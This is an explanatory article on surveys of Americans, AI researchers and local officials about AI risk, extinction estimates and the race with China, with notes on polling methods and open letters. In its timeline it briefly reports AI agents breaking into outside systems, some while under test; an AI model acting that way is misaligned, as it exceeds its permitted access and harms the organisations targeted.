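# Concern about AI and the AI race: surveys of scientists, policymakers and the public, and the part played by the news media

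## What the surveys measure, and what is meant by the AI race

Since about 2016, researchers and polling organisations have asked scientists, officials and the public whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worries them, what they expect it to do, and whether their country should hurry to build it. Much of this work comes from the United States. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them and is moving too fast, but most also say it matters that the United States leads the world in it.

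In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, questioned 3,488 adults about AI. Fifty-two per cent felt more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the same respondents called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. At least 29 per cent must hold both views, since the 52 per cent who are more concerned and the 77 per cent who give American leadership at least some importance add up to 129 per cent. Without the "somewhat important" answers, the two groups need not overlap, because 52 and 43 add up to only 95.

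Other polls have found similar results. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. In that poll, 64 per cent said AI is developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A week earlier, a poll by CBS News and the polling firm YouGov found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that most think the country must develop AI faster than China does. They would like development to be slower, but very few want it stopped altogether (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

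Some of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "concern", which covers several different things, and some from the word "race".

### Four meanings of concern

The most familiar thing the surveys measure is a feeling of worry. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A respondent who dislikes customer-service chatbots and a respondent who fears human extinction can give the same answer. The results also depend on how the question is framed. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters how worried they were, without setting worry against excitement, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 per cent were extremely or very worried. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 52 per cent of Pew's respondents who were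 more concerned than excited, because another 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited, and some of them may be very worried.

An estimated probability of disaster is a belief, which people can hold with or without much feeling. The direct way to measure it is to ask people for the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI causes human extinction, but polls of the public often ask for a rating in words. In October 2026 ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked how great a risk the growth of AI poses of several outcomes. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. It is hard to tell what probability they had in mind. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty might call it high, given what is at stake, while someone else might use the word only for anything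 above even odds. In the same poll 57 per cent called AI bad for society, so at least 24 per cent of adults think it bad without seeing a high risk of extinction. They may have other risks in mind, since 73 per cent of those polled saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

Issue priority is how much AI matters to people compared with everything else they care about. A voter may be sure that AI will do more harm than good and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. The strictest survey question asks voters to choose from a list the issue that mattered most to their vote. A looser one asks whether a given issue was a factor at all, and the two can give very different impressions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls at the November midterms that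 AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

Supporting a policy is also different from expecting AI to do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among adults, 68 per cent answered "too little", but only 39 per cent expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative. At least 28 per cent therefore think the government has done too little without expecting AI to do the country net harm. The gap is wider among heavy users of AI, of whom 63 per cent said "too little" and 29 per cent expected a negative effect. Conversely, a person who fears AI may want no new rules because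 they trust the federal government even less.

The "too fast" question in the Associated Press poll does not clearly fit any one of these meanings. Respondents judged the pace of development but were not asked what anyone should do about it, so the 64 per cent figure does not measure support for a law.

Academic writers use different terms for much of this. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found researchers using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Biały and colleagues suggest keeping "perception" for how people understand AI's role, "attitude" for how they evaluate it, "opinion" for a judgement they put into words, and "acceptance" for willingness to use it. Trust overlaps with the other four. None of the five terms covers issue priority, which is perhaps the sense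 of "concern" that politicians care about most.

### Race and arms race

People use "AI race" for two contests. In the commercial one, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta compete to build the most capable AI first. The international one is between countries, nearly always the United States and China.

Pollsters have described the drawback of developing AI slowly in different ways. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77 per cent wanted businesses to get AI right even if that slowed progress, and 23 per cent wanted rapid advances despite possible errors. In the Fox News poll, the drawback was losing ground to "countries like China", and 8 in 10 voters still preferred the careful approach.

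Company leaders often treat the race between companies and the race between countries as one. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* noted that when the public debate about slowing down began in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that citizens of a democracy should cheer for his company over authoritarian governments, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had argued that the United States must not slow down because China might race ahead. A year later, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* described the same reasoning as a common argument against regulation among chief executives and lobbyists. They argue that a rule that slows down companies would set the country back in its race with China. This assumes that China would continue at full speed while American firms waited, an assumption that people who favour an international agreement reject.

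The race narrative is the description of AI development as a contest with a winner. The White House adopted it in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the plan's opening claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". People still disagree about whether the United States and China are in such a race, and about what would count as winning it.

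An arms race is a narrower kind of race, in which each side builds weapons, or military AI, because the other side does, and each addition gives the rival a reason for the next one. It needs no finishing line and may leave both sides less safe than before. The Cold War had both kinds of contest. The space race had a goal that one side could reach first, and the Moon landing largely settled it, while the nuclear build-up between the same two powers went on. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a Gallup survey that compares AI with the space race. Only 15 per cent of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, whereas in 1965 nearly half thought the United States was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is loose because the AI question was about the future and the space question was about the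 position at the time.

Polls on AI "leadership" seldom show which contest respondents have in mind. In the spring of 2025 RAND, a policy research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". Seventy-two per cent chose 6 or more, and RAND took this as a resounding yes to the question whether the public regards AI as a contest the country must win. That reading seems too strong, because the question did not mention any trade-offs, and a person can think it important to lead in a technology, as in medicine or film, without believing that second place is a defeat. RAND's further analysis also casts doubt on that reading. People more familiar with AI rated US leadership higher but were no more worried than others about China leading, and RAND suggested that leading appeals to many Americans because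 of the technology's opportunities.

### The tools of the pollster and the media researcher

A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited at random from the whole population, usually from lists of addresses. NORC and Ipsos run such panels. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers; YouGov (2026) describes its own panel as opt-in. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting corrects only for differences the pollster knows about. If people who enjoy filling in online surveys are also more at ease with AI than others of their age and education, weighting will not correct for that difference.

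The margin of error is how far a result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin for a share *p* at the usual 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Annenberg's 1,320 respondents and a share of one half, the formula gives 2.7 percentage points. Annenberg publishes a margin of 3.48 because weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. The "design effect" of 1.67 measures that loss. It multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.67, which makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Subgroups such as young Republicans have wider margins still.

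Changes over time need the same caution. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of respondents who told Annenberg that government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The interval for that change is a rise of 6.9 to 16.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

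The margin of error does not account for bad wording, the order of the questions, or the people who never answered. The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. For panels, the rates at each stage are multiplied, so if 20 per cent of those invited agree to join and 60 per cent of members complete a given survey, the overall rate is 12 per cent. A low rate does not bias the results if the people who are missing think like those who answered, but this is difficult to check. Annenberg's figure of 93 per cent is the share of one wave's respondents who also answered the next, and does not measure how many people declined at the start.

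In research on the news media, a frame is the angle a text takes on an issue, which makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out. For example, a reporter can present the same new model as a lead over China or as a danger to jobs. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them, so it concerns the priority people give an issue more than their worry about it. In a content analysis, researchers or software apply fixed rules to count the themes or frames in each of a set of texts. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages or wordings and compare their answers. A difference larger than chance would explain can be attributed to what people read.

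Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60 per cent were surveys, 12.4 per cent were survey experiments and 3.2 per cent were analyses of news media. The figure for news media analyses is probably too low, because the search terms all concerned public opinion, attitudes or trust and will have missed many studies of news coverage. The United States was the most studied country, at 28.3 per cent of the studies, followed by Germany at 9.6 per cent.

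### Events against which to read the polls

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and a general public begins to use AI that converses.
- **March and May 2023:** AI researchers and executives sign open letters warning of the dangers of advanced AI.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes "Winning the Race".
- **July to September 2026:** It emerges that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have broken into outside systems, some of them while under test. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, lists private companies, research institutions and several government agencies among the targets.
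- **September 2026:** Leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and President Trump objects that China would gain, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* recounts. At the end of the month major AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal and external reviews.
- **November 2026:** The United States holds its midterm elections.

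Pew's June survey was therefore taken before the break-ins became public, the Associated Press poll just after the calls for a slowdown, and the ABC poll after the accord. Support for slowing AI down predates all three. In the summer of 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, commissioned YouGov to poll American voters, and Vox reported that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The Associated Press poll used different wording and a different sample, so its lower figure of 64 per cent is not evidence of a decline. Because a majority already favoured slowing down three years before the incidents, the incidents cannot have created that majority, though they may have strengthened it.

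## Surveys and open letters of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers about the technology's dangers in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, held in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The series is best known for the January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A team at University College London (UCL) later surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both results can be right, because one measures how likely researchers think extinction is and the other measures what worries them most.

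### The AI Impacts surveys

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues. In October 2023 it expanded to six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace posted in October 2025 to answer critics of the method, 15 per cent of those contacted took part.

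The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered before the models and break-ins of 2025 and 2026, so even the newest round shows opinion from nearly two years ago.

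In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limited the cause to human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third limited the period to the next 100 years.

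Every respondent also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by giving a probability to each of five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The first round had only this last question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 per cent for the worst outcome.

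| Round | Researchers analysed | Median chance of extinction or similar (general version) | Year by which HLMI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled between the last two rounds, but this overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to pick round numbers when they estimate probabilities, so probably few answers lie between 5 and 10 per cent. If 49 per cent of respondents say 10 or more and most of the others say 5 or less, the median is 5. If another 2 per cent move from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10.

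The mean has varied less than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, gives a mean of 16.2 per cent for 2023. In December 2024 it was 18.3 per cent. The mean is well above the median because some researchers give very high numbers. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the question. In the newest round, with the three versions combined, 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent at least 25 per cent.

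The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers in these surveys. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

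The answers on extinction varied less, but as a group the researchers rated extinction through loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI in general. In 2023 the median estimate was 10 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second, although losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no respondent contradicted himself.

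Researchers are divided on whether AI should slow down. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. In the polls of the American public from 2023 and 2026, people who wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast outnumbered those with the opposite view by at least eight to one. The questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between researchers and the public.

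Researchers agree far more about safety research. In 2016, 47 per cent thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68 per cent thought so. In the newest AI Impacts round, 72 per cent wanted more or much more safety research. A researcher can hold this view while putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and wanting AI to advance faster.

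Many researchers who see a substantial chance of disaster are also hopeful. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Most respondents were troubled by dangers other than extinction. In the December 2024 sample, 83 per cent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure for large-scale manipulation of public opinion was 77 per cent, according to Portfolio. For powerful AI with badly chosen goals, it was 46 per cent.

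### Objections to the extinction question

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected sharp criticism of the 2023 round from other AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought that many of them came from the perspective of people who expect doom, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist. The question about the long-run effects of HLMI does require this, but the three extinction questions do not, and a respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero to them.

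Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Respondents who imagine an engineered plague, a war between states or a slow loss of political power may all give the same 10 per cent. Grace acknowledges in the *FAQ* that she cannot tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to "disempowerment", and respondents' written comments suggest that the share for extinction may be low. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore went further than the survey question, which also covered disempowerment.

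Some critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that this charge is hard to answer, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea of AI driving humanity extinct. She adds in the *FAQ* that much of the survey's money went on paying respondents $50 each, so that people without strong views would also take part.

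The UCL team argues that surveys asking researchers for probabilities present them as having privileged knowledge of the future and conceal how uncertain and divided they are. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts in 2026 about the risk of AI ending humanity before 2050, three mathematics professors put it between 60 and 80 per cent and others called it low. A third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

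Grace agrees that the numbers are poor forecasts. She defends them because many people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. That seems right, since 10 per cent can be an inaccurate forecast and still show how concerned researchers are, as long as they mean it.

It is uncertain whether respondents mean the figures they give. The *FAQ* discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates for extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in per cent. Grace doubts that this would happen widely, since a respondent who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5, and many entered 10 or 50. But if AI researchers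 did react in the same way, the finding that half of them see a substantial risk would be in doubt, so the test would be worth including in the next round.

The main statistical worry is about the researchers who never answered, who were 85 per cent of those invited in 2023 and 90 per cent in 2024. People who fear AI might be keener to take part. Grace's replies vary in strength:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who knew AI Impacts could still guess.
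- About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. This rules out a mass walkout over the extinction questions, but it has no bearing on those who never opened the survey.
- Only about 10 per cent called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, so there cannot have been many AI safety specialists in the sample.
- Among respondents who had thought about that subject "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar was also 5 per cent.

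The last point is the most persuasive, because a danger that people have hardly thought about is unlikely to be their reason for joining a survey. It does not show what the other 85 per cent think. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

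Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, attendees answered nearly the same question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent.

### The survey that asked for one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the UCL researchers, who wanted to hear from scientists without asking them for forecasts. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on the online archive arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and in June and July 2024 they e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The pool was wider than that of AI Impacts because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Among the 4,260 people whose responses the team analysed, 87 per cent said the benefits of AI equalled or outweighed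 the risks, and 9 per cent said the risks were greater.

The survey then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people replied in their own words. The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three.

| Main worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
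| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| AI progress stalling or pausing | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics, including international competition | 0.2% |

The bottom row, which bears on whether researchers fear an AI race, shows 0.2 per cent, or about seven people. In the summer of 2024, then, few researchers were mainly concerned with rivalry between countries, although some who wrote about malicious use were thinking of armed forces.

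O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It does not refute the AI Impacts medians, because the same researchers could produce both results. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, 25 put it at 5 per cent, and 35 put it at 10 per cent or more. The median is then 5 per cent. Suppose also that nearly all of them are sure that criminals will use AI for fraud and propaganda. Asked for their one greatest worry, 3 could name extinction and 97 something they think more likely or closer at hand. Those 97 would include at least 32 of the 35 who gave the highest probabilities of extinction.

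These findings are still in some tension, because a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a person who weighed worries by multiplying probability and harm would put extinction ahead of deepfakes. Perhaps people do not choose their worries that way, or perhaps researchers come up with the 5 per cent figure when surveyed and seldom think about it otherwise. The surveys do not show which explanation is right, because neither put both questions to the same people.

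Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 per cent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But when asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent named malicious use and 28.2 per cent named structural effects such as the concentration of power and economic upheaval. Fewer chose alignment than either of these. With 103 respondents the margin of error is about 10 points even for a random sample, but the pattern matches the two large surveys.

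The 3 per cent also depends on how finely the UCL team divided the replies. Existential risk, alignment and control, and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) are separate categories. Together they account for at most 8.4 per cent of replies, which would be close to the share for misinformation, or less if some replies fell into more than one of the three. The paper does combine the related categories for how people use AI, from malicious use to uncritical use, and reports that nearly 25 per cent of replies mentioned at least one. Whether the three risk categories are counted separately or together, extinction is the main worry of a minority.

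The paper gives no measure of how often two coders agreed on how to code a reply. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and points out that more people worried about control of advanced AI than the 3 per cent suggests.

Non-response is a bigger problem for the UCL survey than for AI Impacts. The UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts every survey that someone started. Only 5,318 people finished, and the 4,260 in the analysis are 4.3 per cent of those invited. The team did not pay participants. Grace complains in the *FAQ* that UCL dropped a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no attempt to measure bias from non-response. The UCL team assumes that some self-selection took place, but nobody knows in which direction it would push the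 results.

Neither survey provides much evidence of what people think at the companies that build the most capable models. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. The alternative is a set of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of extinction at about a half and another at no less than 10 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's admission that they are not representative.

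Both large surveys are from 2024, and there is little newer evidence on whether researchers now favour a slowdown. In the more recent Cybernews poll, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, a further 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Support for slowing or halting development was well above the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. But the Cybernews question covered only the most powerful models, and its sample was small and selected differently, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend.

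A larger recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recruited 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, and did not limit its panel to AI scientists. Some were nominated by colleagues, and others put themselves forward on a public form. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see the others' reasoning, and revise their answers. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

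The panel's threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than the one behind the AI Impacts results, so its result sounds more alarming. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses was enough. The panel took the race seriously, placing "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks. However, a panel rating a list that includes competition will give it more weight than researchers who have to think of it unprompted, as in the UCL study.

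### Researchers compared with the public

In surveys that compare AI researchers with the public, the researchers are more hopeful about AI. The best known of these surveys, published by the Pew Research Center in 2025, compared the answers of 1,013 AI experts with those of American adults. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups nevertheless wanted more regulation.

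The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on who counts as an expert. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the public with people who work on AI and language technology, and found that 33 per cent of the practitioners and 10 per cent of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. Both figures are lower than Pew's, and neither group had a majority that expected an overall benefit in any area of life.

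UCL compared its results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Among the public, 28 per cent thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, about three times the share among researchers, and 36 per cent did not believe that AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 per cent of researchers. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because UCL's respondents worked in 92 countries, but it suggests that the public is gloomier more because it expects fewer benefits than because it fears different harms.

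Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard reached a similar result by another route. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8 per cent, and compared them with a sample of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, here answers about risks and benefits. O’Donovan and colleagues give the shares:

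| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists sees both high risks and high benefits in AI. This fits the AI Impacts finding that many optimists also see a real chance of disaster. A single question on whether AI is good or bad would miss much of this.

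Expecting faster progress in AI doesn't seem to explain the public's greater pessimism either. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, asked experts and the public the same questions, and the public expected less progress on 71 per cent of them. The experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent.

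None of these comparisons measured whether researchers would accept more risk to reach advanced AI sooner. The closest was a survey of 475 AAAI members, in which 77 per cent put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, and 23 per cent chose the reverse. The question did not mention China or any other rival, so the results don't show how many would change their answer if they thought someone else would get there first. In the same survey, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and anyone who believes that gives up little by not pursuing AGI directly. The survey predates the models of summer 2026. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, a smaller majority, 52.4 per cent, thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3 per cent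 said it already exists.

### Open letters

Open letters have reached a far larger audience than any of these surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not all stop quickly. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

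The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May 2023 asked for much less. It called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no pause, law or treaty. Bengio signed again, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This time heads of the leading companies signed too. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among them. Signing did not require them to stop building more capable models, and they continued to build them.

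The number of signatures on such a letter does not measure opinion in the field, and this applies to later letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, as well as the first two. A survey has a list of the people it invited and records the answers of those who disagree, while a letter has no such list and no record of those who read it and declined to sign. In the newest AI Impacts round, about 760 researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 per cent chance, and about 730 gave it a lower chance. If Grace had instead collected signatures under the sentence "The chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10 per cent", she might have published about 760 names, and readers would have learned nothing about the other 730 researchers.

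The number of signatures also depends on how widely the organisers circulate the text, how long they keep it open, and whether they accept signatures from people outside the field. A signature doesn't show how strongly the signatory agrees. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent could both sign the 2023 statement in good conscience. The letters do show that particular people, some with a commercial interest in playing down the danger, were willing to sign publicly, which an anonymous survey cannot show.

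## Surveys of policymakers

Legislators and officials can turn concern about AI into laws, budgets and treaties, but they are harder to survey than researchers or the public. Two American surveys asked officials about AI at length. One covered elected town and county officials in 2022 and 2023, and the other covered 111 people with national security experience in 2026. Most local officials expected AI to do harm in several areas, and by 2023 about three-quarters wanted government to regulate it. The national security respondents expected human-level AI by about 2032 and many feared losing control of it, but they disagreed over whether to favour speed or safety.

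### Why officials are hard to survey

The groups of policymakers that matter most are small. Congress, for example, has only 535 voting members. If a tenth of them answered a survey, the same response rate as in the newest AI Impacts round, there would be about 54 respondents. The margin of error would be around 13 percentage points even if they were a random sample.

Busy politicians may hand a questionnaire to their staff, so the survey may record an aide's view, or an aide's guess at what the politician would say. Officials who answer for themselves may give the party line instead of their private belief, since a senator who calls AI a threat to humanity may have to defend the statement to party leaders and donors. Anonymity reduces this pressure, but it prevents outsiders from checking who took part.

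Senior security officials are particularly hard to survey. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach. Researchers can instead survey local officials, of whom there are many thousands, or recruit senior people through personal contacts, without a random sample.

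### Local officials in the United States

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local officials before and after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials for researchers, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 from a fresh sample in May and June 2023. Republicans made up 57 per cent of the respondents and Democrats 36 per cent, counting most independents under the party they lean towards. The team knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, which questioned 690 local officials, mainly about particular uses such as self-driving vehicles.

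The survey asked officials what effects they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, in their own community and in the country. It also asked whether government should regulate AI, whether each of fifteen federal policies would benefit the country, and whether the officials felt ready to make decisions about AI. Each official saw only a random selection from the longer lists, so the figure for any one policy comes from about a third of the 1,028 respondents and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

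| Effect expected from AI, 2025–2050 | Share of local officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More innovation in the United States | 62% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Higher chance of a war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker American democracy | 53% |
| Better local transport and infrastructure | 51% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

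The question about war was the survey's closest to the topic of the AI race. More than half of these officials thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, and another 24 per cent said they did not know, one of the highest shares of "don't know" answers for any item. The survey had no questions about the reasons for their answers or about whether the United States should develop AI faster than China.

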